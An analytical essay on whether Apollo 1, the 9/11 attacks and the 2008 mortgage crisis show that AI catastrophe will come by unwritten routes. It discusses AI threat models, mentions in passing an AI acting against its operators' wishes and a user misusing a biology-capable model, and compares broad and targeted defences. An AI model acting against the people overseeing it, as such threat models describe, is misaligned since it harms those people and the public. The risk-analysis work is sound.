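# Failures of imagination: whether past catastrophes show that AI catastrophe will come from an unwritten threat model

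## What it means for a catastrophe to be unanticipated

One claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is that a catastrophe, if one comes, is more likely to arrive by a route no one has written down than by one somebody has described. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reserves the word "catastrophe" for harm on the scale of several million deaths, or a severe disruption of the world's social and political order. Someone can accept the claim and still think such an event very improbable, because the claim is only about how the risk divides between written and unwritten routes.

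People who claim that AI catastrophe will come from an unwritten threat model usually argue from history. They say that planners failed to imagine the attacks of 11 September 2001, the financial crisis of 2008 and the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, and that people planning for AI have no reason to expect to do better. Whether this argument works depends a good deal on what "failed to imagine" means, because people use the phrase for situations that have little in common.

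A written route of this kind is called a threat model. LessWrong's *Threat Models (AI)*, an index page on a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, defines the term as a story of how a particular risk plays out. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah would like such a story to include both a development model of how people come to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what human minds can do) and a risk model of how that AI leads to existential catastrophe. In one simple AI threat model, a company trains an AI system with extensive knowledge of biology, a malicious user uses it to help make a pathogen and releases the pathogen, and very many people die.

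Chin divides the same story into a hazard (the model's capability), an event (the release) and a consequence (mass injury and death), and would rather not call it a threat model, because in computer security a "threat" implies an attacker and some of the ways AI could do harm involve none. That objection to the word is fair, but the claim depends on the wider sense, which covers harm with or without an attacker. The pathway is the chain of causes by which a catastrophe actually comes about, and the question is how often it matches a threat model written down beforehand.

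LessWrong lists about a hundred posts on threat models, the oldest from March 2019. Not quite all of them concern AI (one asks whether a prion disease of deer will spread to humans). Chin nevertheless complains that most writing on AI catastrophe stays vague, and that few authors trace concrete steps from today's systems to disaster. Both can be true, because a threat model can be written down in more or less detail.

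### Where the phrase comes from

Popular accounts trace the phrase "failure of imagination" to Frank Borman, an astronaut on the board that investigated the Apollo 1 fire. On 27 January 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were in their capsule on the pad at Cape Kennedy for a ground test when fire broke out in the cabin's pure oxygen atmosphere and killed all three. The 1998 television series *From the Earth to the Moon* dramatised Borman's appearance before Congress in April 1967.

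Borman's testimony to Congress was more specific than the phrase "failure of imagination". In the House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *Investigation into Apollo 204 Accident* (1967), he first says that none of the astronauts had given "any serious concern to a fire in a spacecraft", and calls this the crux of the problem. Donald Rumsfeld, then a congressman and in 2001 the Secretary of Defense, found that hard to believe of people who flew for a living. Under questioning, Borman narrowed his statement, saying that the crews had worried about fire in flight and studied how to deal with it, but had not worried about fire in this test on the ground.

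The phrase "failure of imagination" became famous after the commission that investigated the 11 September 2001 attacks judged that the most important failure had been one of imagination. Commentators used it again to describe Israel's lack of readiness for the Hamas attack of October 2023. In July 2026 Benjamin Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, applied it to AI, telling the US House intelligence committee that existential risk from AI presents a similar challenge.

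### Unlisted, discounted, unaddressed

Imagine a dam above a town. Its engineers keep a safety file listing the ways they think it could fail, and one spring it fails.

Suppose a factory upstream of a dam began releasing a new solvent, which ate through the seals between the dam's concrete blocks and caused it to fail. If no engineer had ever described this reaction, the dam failed by an *unlisted pathway*, one that nobody had described before the event.

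Suppose instead that the file described a flood high enough to pour over the top of the wall. The engineers had estimated that such a flood comes once in 20,000 years, so the owners left the wall as it was. If that flood came, the pathway was *discounted*, meaning that people had described it and judged it too unlikely to act on.

Or suppose inspectors had found water seeping under the foundation, and the owners agreed it could bring the dam down but put off the repair for three budgets in a row. That pathway was *unaddressed*, meaning that people had described it and thought it serious but did too little about it.

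The townspeople can't see the difference between these cases, and in each one some official will probably say that nobody could have expected this. But more imagination would have helped only with the solvent, if at all. The owners in the flood story had already imagined the flood. They needed a better estimate, or a rule for handling rare, ruinous events. Dealing with the seepage required money and someone with the authority to spend it. So if past catastrophes were mostly like the flood and the seepage, the fact that they surprised planners doesn't by itself show that we should expect the unimaginable.

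Real cases are harder to classify than invented ones. An owner who does not want to pay for a repair has a motive to call the danger remote, and if the owner does so, the meeting minutes will make an unaddressed pathway look like a discounted one. In the flood example, the estimate of once in 20,000 years may have been correct. Rare floods do happen, and a single one is weak evidence that the engineers got the number wrong.

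### How finely to describe an event

The larger difficulty is that the same event can belong to different classes, depending on how finely one describes it. Take one more failure of the same dam and describe it at three levels:

1. The dam fails and floods the town.
2. During a heavy flood the spillway gates do not open, and the water rises over the top.
3. During a heavy flood, lightning damages a gauge, the gate controller reads the reservoir as empty and locks both gates, and the hand crank that would have opened them is away for repainting.

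The engineers had certainly foreseen the first, since the town has an evacuation plan, and the second, since stuck gates are in the file. No one had written down the third. Whether they anticipated the failure therefore depends on how specifically we describe it. With enough detail, every catastrophe in history was unforeseen, because nobody ever wrote down the exact sequence in advance, while with a general enough description, none was.

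A written account can reasonably count as a warning if it was detailed enough to lead planners to take a precaution that would have helped. Suppose an engineer who read "the gates stick during a flood" would have kept a second crank on site, and that crank would have opened the gates. Then the account was detailed enough without the lightning and the gauge. If no sensible precaution against stuck gates would have helped, the account was too coarse to count as a warning.

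Borman's evidence shows that a cabin fire was a known hazard, but the planned remedy was for a fire in flight. He testified in the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo Accident* (1967) that crews meant to put out such a fire mainly by venting the cabin to the vacuum outside. That would not work on the launch pad, where the crew needed a hatch they could open in seconds and a rescue team standing by. The hatch took about 90 seconds to open, and the emergency teams were not present because nobody had classed the test as hazardous.

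Nobody had classified the test as hazardous because the criteria depended on whether the spacecraft carried hypergolic fuels, which ignite on contact with each other, and this one carried none. The board's chairman, Floyd Thompson, later explained this to senators in *Apollo Accident*. Officials had classified work on the same spacecraft as hazardous when it was in a vacuum chamber, because of the chamber. When a senator asked about the outstanding deficiencies, Borman, also in *Apollo Accident*, put the failure to classify the test first, ahead of the combustible material in the cabin and the vulnerable wiring. One can call that a failure of imagination, but it was also a flaw in the criteria, which covered fuel when the danger was oxygen.

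Whether an AI catastrophe counts as unanticipated also depends on how specifically the threat is described. Many publications already describe an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people running it and does enormous harm, and at that level of detail hardly any AI catastrophe would be unanticipated. A sequence that specifies the company, the software fault and the order in which three people ignored an alarm will never be published in advance. The claim that catastrophe will come from an unwritten threat model is therefore close to false for the general description and trivially true for the specific one. It is only worth debating at a level in between, where a description would change what a developer or a government does.

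### Unknown to the planners, or to everyone

Even when a pathway is described at a sensible level of detail, calling it "unanticipated" can mean either that it was missing from the planners' own models or that nobody had written it down.

The Apollo fire was outside the planners' model of the test. J. Leland Atwood, president of North American Aviation, which built the capsule, said in Time's *Blind Spot* that danger in a pad test without fuel had been "a little bit beyond my comprehension". Others had recognized the danger. At the hearing before the House Committee on Science and Astronautics, Congressman Wydler cited a December 1965 report in which the Atlantic Research Corporation warned the Air Force's school of aerospace medicine of the extreme risk of fire in what Wydler took to be exactly these conditions. Borman replied that the astronauts had commissioned their own safety study before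 an earlier flight and had known how dangerous a fire would be, but had overlooked that one was likely.

NASA had actual fires to learn from as well as written warnings. Charles counts at least seven oxygen-related fires in American test facilities in *Could the CIA have prevented the Apollo 1 fire?* (The title refers to Valentin Bondarenko, a Soviet trainee who died in an oxygen fire that the Soviet government kept secret. Charles thinks NASA had enough lessons without that one.) Time's *Locking the Fire Doors* reported that Robert Seamans, NASA's deputy administrator, told Congress that earlier ground tests and six years of successful missions had made the agency less alert to fire. On his account, people had known of the danger and stopped taking it seriously, so the pathway was discounted rather than unimagined. The fire that gave rise to the phrase "failure of imagination" was therefore,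 at most, unlisted by the planners.

The claim about AI needs the stronger sense of "unanticipated", because its supporters say that *no one* will have written the pathway down. The historical cases are usually cited to show only that the people in charge had not written it down. Reading more widely, hiring critics and listening to junior engineers are sensible responses if a warning exists somewhere outside the planning office, but they don't help if there is no warning to find.

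The two senses also differ in how one checks them. A single document dated before the event refutes the claim that no one had described it. Historians can hardly ever prove that claim, because a secret file such as the Soviet one can go unread for decades. Historical work is therefore biased against the stronger claim. For AI, the stronger claim also becomes harder to meet over time, because each new threat model on a forum or in a journal leaves fewer pathways that nobody has described, even if no official ever reads it.

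### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that AI catastrophe will come from somewhere unexpected may mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is that *some* of the risk lies in unlisted pathways. Almost nobody disputes this, and people who compile hazard lists often concede it by adding a catch-all entry for everything they could not name. One taxonomy that Chin surveys includes "harms yet to be identified".

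The middle version, which is the actual claim, is that *most* of the risk is unlisted. It is much more demanding because it requires some estimate of the share of risk outside all the lists. A few examples of surprise show that this share is above zero, but they are very little evidence about whether it is above half.

The strongest version draws the practical conclusion that planning should favour broad defences over targeted ones. A *targeted defence* is a safeguard against one described threat, like a second motor for the spillway gates. A *broad defence* is meant to help against many threats, including ones nobody has described. The sirens and evacuation road below the dam are broad defences because they work whether solvent, flood or seepage brings down the dam.

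The practical version does not follow from the middle one, because the better defence depends on how much risk each option removes, not just on how much of the risk is unlisted. Suppose 60% of the total risk is unlisted, and a planner can spend the same money on either a broad defence that cuts every risk by a tenth or a targeted defence that halves one listed threat accounting for 30% of the total. The broad defence removes 10% of the total risk and the targeted one removes 15%, so the targeted defence is the better purchase even though most of the risk is unlisted. If instead only 20% is unlisted but the broad defence cuts every risk by a fifth, it removes 20% of the total and is the better purchase even though most of the risk is listed.

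If a broad defence removes a fraction *b* of all risk, and a targeted defence of equal cost removes a fraction *t* of a threat that makes up a share *s* of the total, the broad one is better when *b* > *s* × *t*. The unlisted share, *u*, affects this comparison only by limiting *s*, which cannot be larger than 1 − *u*. If 90% of the risk were unlisted, even a perfect defence against a single listed threat could remove no more than 10% of the total risk, so a broad defence that removed more than 10% would be better.

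That is the best case for moving from the middle version to the strong one, and it depends on *b*. The planner has to believe that the broad defence will work about as well against unlisted pathways as against listed ones, which nobody can test beforehand. Chin's proposals illustrate the difficulty. Some apply to one step of one pathway, while others apply to a whole class of risks. For example, Chin recommends checking who a company's customers are wherever the harm is intentional. Those checks might well stop an attack that no one has thought of, but they would do nothing about an unlisted accident.

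## The inquiry into the 11 September attacks

On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of the Islamist group al Qaeda hijacked four airliners soon after takeoff from airports on the American East Coast. The hijackers flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in a field in Pennsylvania. About 3,000 people died. Congress set up a bipartisan commission to find out why nobody had stopped the attacks, and the commission reported in 2004.

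The 9/11 Commission explained its verdict of a failure of imagination mostly in the chapter *Foresight-and Hindsight*, which sorts what went wrong into failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The last three have little to do with imagination in the everyday sense. The commissioners noted under policy that neither President Clinton nor President Bush retaliated after al Qaeda bombed the USS *Cole* in October 2000. They faulted the FBI's capabilities because it could not connect what its field agents knew to national priorities. Their account of management failures includes the CIA learning in early 2000 that two al Qaeda operatives, both later among the hijackers, had US visas and that one had flown to Los Angeles, without alerting the FBI.

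In December 1998 George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, wrote to his officials that "we are at war" with al Qaeda and that he wanted no people or resources spared. The head of the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, thought the memo applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was meant for the other agencies.

The commissioners discussed two things under imagination, and the first was the size of the danger. Al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before the attacks. Both presidents told the commission that they had understood Osama bin Laden, al Qaeda's leader, to be dangerous, but the commissioners doubted that either had grasped how many people he might kill, or how soon. Even Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator and probably its most insistent voice on al Qaeda, underestimated the danger.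 On 4 September 2001 he asked Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, to picture the day after an attack that killed hundreds of Americans. The commissioners remarked that he did not write "thousands". Officials had already identified this danger but underestimated its size, so the failure resembles the flood at the dam more than the solvent.

The second was the method of attack, the use of an airliner as a weapon. The commission's own evidence on this point fits poorly with its verdict of a failure of imagination, although the method is what people usually have in mind when they cite the attacks as proof that planners can't foresee catastrophes.

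### Earlier descriptions of aircraft as weapons

The commissioners listed about a dozen times before September 2001 when someone had described, tried or rehearsed something similar, though some of these are better evidence than others.

Several of the earlier signs that terrorists might use planes as weapons were weak. In 1994 an Algerian group hijacked an airliner, most likely to blow it up over Paris. The 9/11 Commission explained in its notes that the better-known story, that they meant to hit the Eiffel Tower, came from press speculation about a passenger's account of the hijackers' discussions. In 1995 Abdul Hakim Murad, an accomplice in a plot to bomb airliners over the Pacific, told the Philippine authorities that he and his partner Ramzi Yousef had talked about flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In August 1998 US intelligence heard of a Libyan group that wanted to fly an aircraft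 into the World Trade Center. An official at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, found this improbable because the Libyans had no aircraft with enough range. The agency closed the file a year later, after coming to distrust the source. In September 1998 someone walked into an American consulate in East Asia and described a possible plot to fly a plane full of explosives into a US city, but nobody could corroborate that either.

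An analyst had decent reasons to set aside any one of these. But other descriptions came from officials who had worked out the possibility themselves, without relying on informants. In 1998 Clarke ran a paper exercise in which terrorists seized a Learjet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards Washington. He asked the Pentagon, the FAA and the Secret Service what they could do. Pentagon officials replied that they could send up fighters from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, but would need the president to set the rules for opening fire and had no mechanism for asking him. The exercise ended without settling the matter. In March 2000 a trial attorney at the Justice Department, apparently on his own initiative, wrote 34 pages on the law of shooting down aircraft over the United States. He observed that a fuelled Boeing 747 had to be considered "capable of destroying virtually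 any building" in the world.

In August 1999, FAA intelligence analysts wrote a paper on how bin Laden might use a hijacking. One of their main scenarios was a "suicide hijacking operation", but they judged it unlikely, "an option of last resort", because it would leave no chance to bargain. They assumed that al Qaeda would seize a plane to win the release of prisoners, above all Omar Abdel Rahman, the "Blind Sheikh", who was serving a life sentence for his part in a plot to blow up sites in New York.

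The analysts' reasoning would have been sound if al Qaeda had wanted to free prisoners, but that motive was a guess, and the government already had a written reason to doubt it. In a July 1995 national estimate, the intelligence agencies had warned that the men who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 meant to kill many people, not to achieve a more traditional political goal. The 9/11 Commission found that in spring 2001, after reports of a possible hostage plot, the FAA still sent airlines a circular about hijackers who might want to free prisoners.

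So the FAA analysts did imagine the attack, but persuaded themselves to discount it. John Gannon, who chaired the National Intelligence Council in 1999, said much the same of his own colleagues. Asked whether terrorists could turn an airliner into a missile, he said "nobody would have ruled that out" (Berkeley Daily Planet, 2002).

### What the planners missed

Some people whose job was to think about this threat did miss it. After TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996, President Clinton asked Vice President Al Gore to lead a commission on aviation security. Its members consulted widely, inside and outside government, but their report mentioned neither suicide hijackings nor the use of aircraft as weapons. They worried mainly about bombs on planes, though they also criticised the lax screening of passengers and carry-on bags. By then Murad had told the Philippine authorities about the idea of flying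 a plane into CIA headquarters. The Gore Commission's omission is probably the best evidence in this case of a literal failure of imagination, and it counts against the view that asking more experts is enough.

The military's failure of imagination was narrower. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) had practised for two years against hijackers who tried to fly airliners into American targets. In one drill the target was the World Trade Center, according to a USA Today story summarised in The Week's *Eerie drills*. But the hijackers in NORAD's drills always took off from abroad, so its planners assumed they would have time to identify the target and get fighters into the air.

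For an ordinary hijacking, the FAA would ask the Pentagon for a fighter escort, which would follow five miles behind the airliner to report anything unusual and help with search and rescue. Under these protocols, which the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17* explains did not provide for an interception, a pilot could have followed the airliner until it hit the building without trying to stop it.

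In 2001 NORAD officers proposed adding a scenario to an exercise called Positive Force in which a hijacked airliner coming from overseas would crash into the Pentagon. The planners turned it down. The Mail & Guardian's *‘Unrealistic’ war game pooh-poohed before 9/11* (2004) dates this to five months before the attacks and gives the reason as "too unrealistic". According to the commission, the planners also thought that a hijacking would distract from the exercise, which was about a war in Korea. Military officials told CBS News that the planners rejected several other proposals too. Leaving a terrorist attack out of a Korean war game is defensible, but it would be easier to defend if somebody had then put the scenario into a different exercise.

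### A method that nobody applied

The commissioners did not conclude that the government needed more creative people. Imagination, they wrote, "is not a gift usually associated with bureaucracies", and they wanted agencies to turn it into a routine. They thought a suitable routine already existed. After Pearl Harbor, American intelligence agencies spent decades developing ways to detect a surprise attack, mostly with the Soviet Union in mind. The commissioners boiled these down to four steps, and for each they described what officials had failed to do about aircraft:

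1. *Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.* The CIA's Counterterrorist Center never analysed how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon, and never worked through the problem from al Qaeda's side. The commissioners believed that such an analysis would soon have exposed the plan's bottleneck: al Qaeda needed people who were willing to die and could also fly a large jet, and it had never used any before.
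2. *Identify telltale signs of the most dangerous possibilities.* The center drew up no such signs for this kind of attack. An obvious one would have been suspected terrorists training on large jets or trying to buy advanced flight simulators.
3. *Collect intelligence on those signs where feasible.* Since nobody had listed flight training as a sign, nobody had orders to look for it. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix reported that possible extremists were taking aviation courses in Arizona. In August agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student who had been behaving suspiciously. Tenet received a briefing on the arrest under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", and it had no effect on the government's warnings.
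4. *Adopt defences against the most dangerous possibilities, or at least arrange to get earlier warning.* No agency examined how well an aircraft could resist hijackers, or how the country could resist an aircraft that they controlled. The commissioners thought that a serious review could have led the FAA to harden cockpit doors, put air marshals on domestic flights, expand the no-fly list and prepare crews for a different kind of hijacker.

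They concluded from this that the methods had not failed, because officials had "not really tried" them. They allowed one important exception for al Qaeda's efforts to get chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Analysts had applied the methods to those efforts, so the government did know how to use them against terrorists.

It did not use them on aircraft for mundane reasons. In 1992 a study for Robert Gates, then the director of central intelligence, recommended strengthening the role of the official responsible for warning, but the idea made little progress under his successors. Responsibility for warning of terrorist attacks passed to the Counterterrorist Center, where 30 to 40 analysts spent most of their time on questions about collecting intelligence. The center set up a branch for strategic assessment in July 2001, but the branch's chief did not start work until 10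 September.

Because officials skipped the four steps, the attacks provide very little evidence about how much organised foresight can achieve. If officials had worked through the steps and still missed the attacks, that would suggest that organised foresight cannot anticipate every catastrophe.

The method might not have worked. The commissioners wrote their example of a telltale sign knowing exactly what the hijackers had done, and they quoted the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's warning that a signal is always clear after the event. Still, the sign could have been identified beforehand. In 1998 FBI headquarters had asked its field offices to check whether Islamist extremists were taking flying lessons, though the FAA's intelligence staff never heard about it. The FAA's 1999 paper gives a stronger reason for doubt. It made a fair start on the first step but ranked the right scenario last,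 because of a wrong assumption about what al Qaeda wanted. A routine that forces people to write down a scenario therefore can't guarantee that they will rank it properly.

### The volume of warnings

Clarke gave the best defence of the analysts, though he had good reason to be hard on them. In *Testimony Before the 9/11 Commission*, Clarke (2004) pointed out that the intelligence about al Qaeda using aircraft as weapons was five or six years old by 2001 and, as far as he knew, had not recurred. Over those years the agencies had produced tens of thousands, "probably hundreds of thousands", of reports on terrorist threats. He thought analysts could be forgiven for not dwelling on this intelligence.

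His figure is plausible. The FAA's intelligence unit alone received nearly 200 threat-related items a day, or about 70,000 a year. If 100,000 reports had reached the analysts and a dozen of them described aircraft being used as weapons, an analyst reading at random would have found one in about every 8,300, with nothing to mark it as more important than the rest. The inquiry had a much easier job because it could start from the attack and search backwards.

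Telltale signs are supposed to help people deal with a flood of reports, because someone looking for flight students can ignore nearly everything else. But every scenario on the list needs its own signs, so a long enough list would again leave people with too many reports to follow. It is hard to say how much this would have mattered in 2001. Clarke had asked for an FAA advisory on hijacking that year, and when a commissioner asked what he would have done had he also known about Moussaoui, he answered that he would like to think he could have connected the dots. The FBI had not told him about Moussaoui, so in that case the problem was a failure to share information, regardless of how many reports there were.

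In January 2001 Clarke had sent Rice proposals that included more money for the CIA, new reconnaissance flights by Predator drones, and aid to the Northern Alliance, the Afghan faction fighting the Taliban. Senator Slade Gorton asked him whether there was the remotest chance that adopting them all the next day would have prevented the attacks. In a second concession, Clarke accepted that there was not. Another commissioner, Bob Kerrey, disagreed and thought that following Clarke's earlier, more warlike plan would have substantially reduced the risk.

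Clarke's concession applies only to his own proposals, which aimed to wear down al Qaeda in Afghanistan over three to five years. It shows that a slow campaign abroad would have come too late, but it has no bearing on whether stronger cockpit doors would have worked. The commissioners also did not claim that any single fix was sure to succeed. They thought that putting the two known operatives on a watchlist would probably not have stopped the plot by itself, since neither was a pilot and al Qaeda had coped when other recruits failed to enter the country.

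The FAA offered its own version of the volume defence. Its spokeswoman, Laura Brown, said the agency had plenty of information about threats but nothing specific about "means or methods" that would have let it tailor countermeasures, according to UPI's *New Sept. 11 report shows U.S. blunders* (2005). This is hard to reconcile with the 1999 paper, which describes the method quite clearly. The FAA lacked evidence that anyone was planning to use it. The commission's staff did not accept that as an excuse. They argued, in a report covered by CBS News, that the other layers of airline security have to counter the threat when intelligence cannot expose a plot.

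### Discounted or unlisted

The coarser of two descriptions of the pathway is that terrorists hijack an airliner and deliberately fly it into a building. People in at least three parts of the government had described this, so it was listed, but it was mostly discounted. The FAA's analysts thought terrorists would try it only as a last resort, and the exercise planners thought it unrealistic. Both judgements reflected the fact that nobody had hijacked or bombed an American airliner for more than a decade.

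In a smaller part of the case, the threat seems to have gone unaddressed. Clarke had organised an air defence for the Atlanta Olympics in 1996, and afterwards he and the Secret Service wanted a permanent one for Washington, with radar, helicopters and anti-aircraft missiles. The Treasury Department, which then ran the Secret Service, would not approve the plan, and Clarke could not get the White House budget office to pay for it. It is unclear whether the officials who refused thought the threat remote or the cost too high. In the 9/11 Commission's *Day Two of the Eighth Public Hearing*, Clarke recalled that when you propose such a thing before an attack, "people tend to think you're nuts", which suggests that they discounted the threat. The budget office's part in another dispute suggests that cost was the obstacle. Congress had ordered better passenger screening in 1996, but the rule was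 still not in force in September 2001, and FAA officials blamed the budget office's worries about cost.

In finer detail, the pathway was four teams with short knives seizing four domestic flights on the same morning, each team including a hijacker who had learned to fly at an American school. The commission found no document that described this. At that level of detail, the planners had not listed the attack, and no one has shown that anybody outside al Qaeda had.

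The coarser level is the better one for judging the planners, because it was detailed enough to act on. Planners didn't need to know the number of teams or the length of the knives to see that cockpit doors should be hard to break down, or that crews should no longer be trained to cooperate with hijackers. The passengers on the fourth plane, United Flight 93, had only the coarse description. They learned by phone that other hijackers had flown planes into the World Trade Center, and within the hour they attacked the hijackers on their own plane, which went down about 20 minutes' flying time short of Washington. The passengers had a great advantage over any analyst in 1999, because they knew the description was true.

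A more detailed description of the threat would have made a difference only in air defence. Fighters waiting for a plane from overseas are badly placed to stop one from Boston, so NORAD needed to be told that the flight might be domestic. The FAA had already raised this possibility in spring 2001, when it warned airports that hijackers who wanted to commit suicide in a spectacular explosion, rather than trade hostages for prisoners, would probably prefer a domestic flight.

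## Mortgage defaults and risk models before the 2008 crisis

House prices in the United States began to fall in 2006, and over the next two years homeowners defaulted on their mortgages in large numbers. The losses reached banks and funds around the world because lenders had sold on many of the loans. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, the government rescued the insurer American International Group (AIG), and financial firms became afraid to lend to one another. A deep recession followed.

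FAA analysts had called a suicide hijacking "an option of last resort", which is hard to score as a forecast. Before 2008, analysts at several banks estimated how much investors would lose if house prices fell, and those at Lehman also estimated how likely a fall was. These estimates make it easier to see which part of the disaster the banks had foreseen and which part was missing from their calculations.

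### How bankers made safe bonds from risky loans

A mortgage-backed security is a bond that passes on the payments from a pool of home loans, often about 2,000 of them. Bankers usually divide the pool into *tranches*, classes of bond that bear losses in a fixed order. The junior tranche loses money first and pays the highest interest. The senior tranche loses money only after defaults have wiped out the tranches below it. A rating agency may therefore give it the top grade, AAA, even when the loans are *subprime*, meaning the borrowers have poor credit records.

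Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain this with two bonds, each of which has a 10% chance of paying nothing and otherwise pays $1. Someone puts both in a fund and sells two claims on it. The junior claim pays $1 only if both bonds pay, and the senior claim pays $1 unless both default. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and the junior claim fails 19% of the time. The fund as a whole is as risky as the two bonds together, but the senior claim is much safer than either bond.

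That leaves many junior claims to sell, and bankers found that they could repeat the procedure on them. If a banker pools a junior claim that fails 19% of the time with an identical one from another fund and divides the result in the same way, the new senior claim fails only when both junior claims fail, which happens 3.6% of the time.

A *collateralized debt obligation*, or CDO, is a security backed by a pool of other debts and divided into tranches of its own. Bankers first made CDOs out of company bonds. The CDOs that caused the damage in 2008 held mainly subprime tranches rated BBB, the lowest investment grade. Ordinary investors had not been keen on those tranches. "So we created the investor," a Credit Suisse banker told a conference. The remark is quoted in *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the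 crisis.

Around 2007, about 60% of all such repackaged securities had an AAA rating, compared with less than 1% of company bonds. Those ratings depended on defaults being at least partly independent. If the two bonds in Coval and colleagues' first fund always default together, the senior claim fails 10% of the time, as often as each bond does.

### Defaults that come together

If a pool holds 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of default, and defaults are independent, the expected number of defaults is five. A senior tranche that loses money only if more than 20 bonds default then has about a two in a hundred million chance of a loss.

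Now suppose there is a 5% chance of a housing bust, and that in a bust each bond has a 90% chance of default. Each bond's overall risk stays at 5% if its chance of default without a bust is about 0.53%, because 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.0053 ≈ 0.05. The expected number of defaults is still five. But the senior tranche now loses money in almost every bust and almost never otherwise, so its chance of a loss is about 5%, more than two million times higher than before.

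The second pool would also look better in most years. Only about one bond in 190 defaults in a year without a bust, so an analyst who studied a long run of such years would conclude that these were unusually good bonds.

Few modellers assumed that defaults were independent. They usually modelled joint default with the Gaussian copula, a family of formulas that the mathematician David X. Li brought into the field from actuarial science. MacKenzie and Spears (2013) trace its history through 114 interviews with people in the market. Their title, *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'*, comes from a magazine headline about Li, but they think the charge against his formula needs qualifying.

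In the one-factor version, each borrower gets a hidden score:

*X* = √*ρ* × *M* + √(1 − *ρ*) × *Z*

*M* is the state of the economy, which is the same for everyone, and *Z* is the borrower's own luck. Both come from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A borrower defaults if *X* falls below a cutoff (about −1.64 for a 5% chance of default). The correlation *ρ* sets how much *X* depends on *M* rather than *Z*. At 0, defaults are independent, and at 1, either everyone defaults or nobody does.

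For the 100-bond pool, a *ρ* of 0.05 gives roughly a 0.07% chance of more than 20 defaults, and a *ρ* of 0.2 gives roughly 2.5%. So a user who enters 0.05 when the true value is 0.2 underestimates the senior tranche's risk by a factor of about 35, even if everything they enter about the individual bonds is correct. Coval and colleagues note that the standard CDO software from all three big rating agencies used some version of this model. A user could have represented a housing bust by entering a high enough correlation, but would have needed a reason to think the correlation was that high.

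Banks also summarised their risks with *value-at-risk*, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only some small fraction of the time, such as 1%. In the pool with independent defaults, the 99% value-at-risk is 11 defaults. It is still 11 if there is a 0.5% chance of a bust in which about 90 bonds default, with each bond's overall risk held at 5%. A risk manager who looks only at that figure cannot tell how bad the worst 1% of outcomes could be.

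### Lehman's forecast

In August 2005 analysts at Lehman Brothers predicted the losses on a pool of subprime loans from the second half of that year. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, reproduce the result:

| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Up 11% a year for the life of the pool | 15% | 1.4% |
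| (unnamed) | Up 8% a year for the life of the pool | 15% | 3.2% |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then up 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | Down 5% a year for three years, then up 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

By 2012, forecasters expected losses of about 22% on loans of this age. House prices had fallen further than in the "meltdown" scenario, so one would expect a loss somewhat above 17.1% based on the table. Lehman's analysts were nearly right about how losses would vary with house prices.

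Other banks did too. A UBS presentation on subprime securities that autumn had the subtitle "Its (Almost) All About Home Prices". In *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009) checked whether this was luck by building default models with only the data available up to 2004. Given the actual path of house prices, the models predicted a large rise in foreclosures, but those using the industry's usual records of individual loans predicted a smaller rise than occurred. Those records make borrowers look safer than they were, because someone who refinances twice and then defaults appears as two successes and one failure.

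So the banks' mistake was mostly in the probabilities they assigned to the scenarios. Weighting each loss by its probability gives an expected loss of 6.0%. Moving another 20 percentage points of probability from the base case to the meltdown raises the expected loss only to 8.3%. That doesn't sound alarming for a single pool, but one fall in house prices would hit every pool at once.

It is harder to say whether 5% was a foolish estimate. As with the flood at the dam, one bad outcome is weak evidence against it, and in 2005 academic economists were still arguing about whether houses were overpriced. But Lehman gave a combined probability of 30% to its two most optimistic scenarios, in which house prices grew by at least 8% a year. The economist Robert Shiller had calculated that real house prices rose by less than 1% a year between 1890 and 2004. John Paulson, a hedge fund manager who had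 never traded mortgages, worked out with a colleague that prices would have to drop almost 40% to return to trend. He then bet on a fall and made $15 billion.

Some analysts also kept expecting a recovery well after prices had started to fall. JPMorgan's analysts titled their February 2007 report "Tentative stabilization in HPA" (house price appreciation) and their September report "Near bottom on HPA", but the title of their November report began "UGLY!"

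A fall in house prices was therefore a discounted pathway. The banks had described it in more than enough detail to act on.

### Why the CDOs failed

The AAA tranches of the original mortgage pools mostly avoided losses. Foote and colleagues report that investors lost money on fewer than 10% of the AAA bonds that private issuers created from mortgages in 2006. The lower tranches, which absorbed losses first, often amounted to more than 20% of a subprime pool. If a lender recovers half of each bad loan, 40% of the borrowers in such a pool can lose their homes before the AAA investors lose any money.

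AAA tranches of CDOs built from subprime securities did far worse, and investors lost money on about 90% of those from 2006. Each of these CDOs held 90 to 100 lower-rated tranches, mostly BBB. Suppose each lower-rated tranche absorbs the losses between 8% and 10% of its own mortgage pool. If every pool loses 5.6%, Lehman's base case, none of these tranches loses anything. If every pool loses 17.1%, they are all worthless, and the CDO has no payments to pass on, even to its AAA investors.

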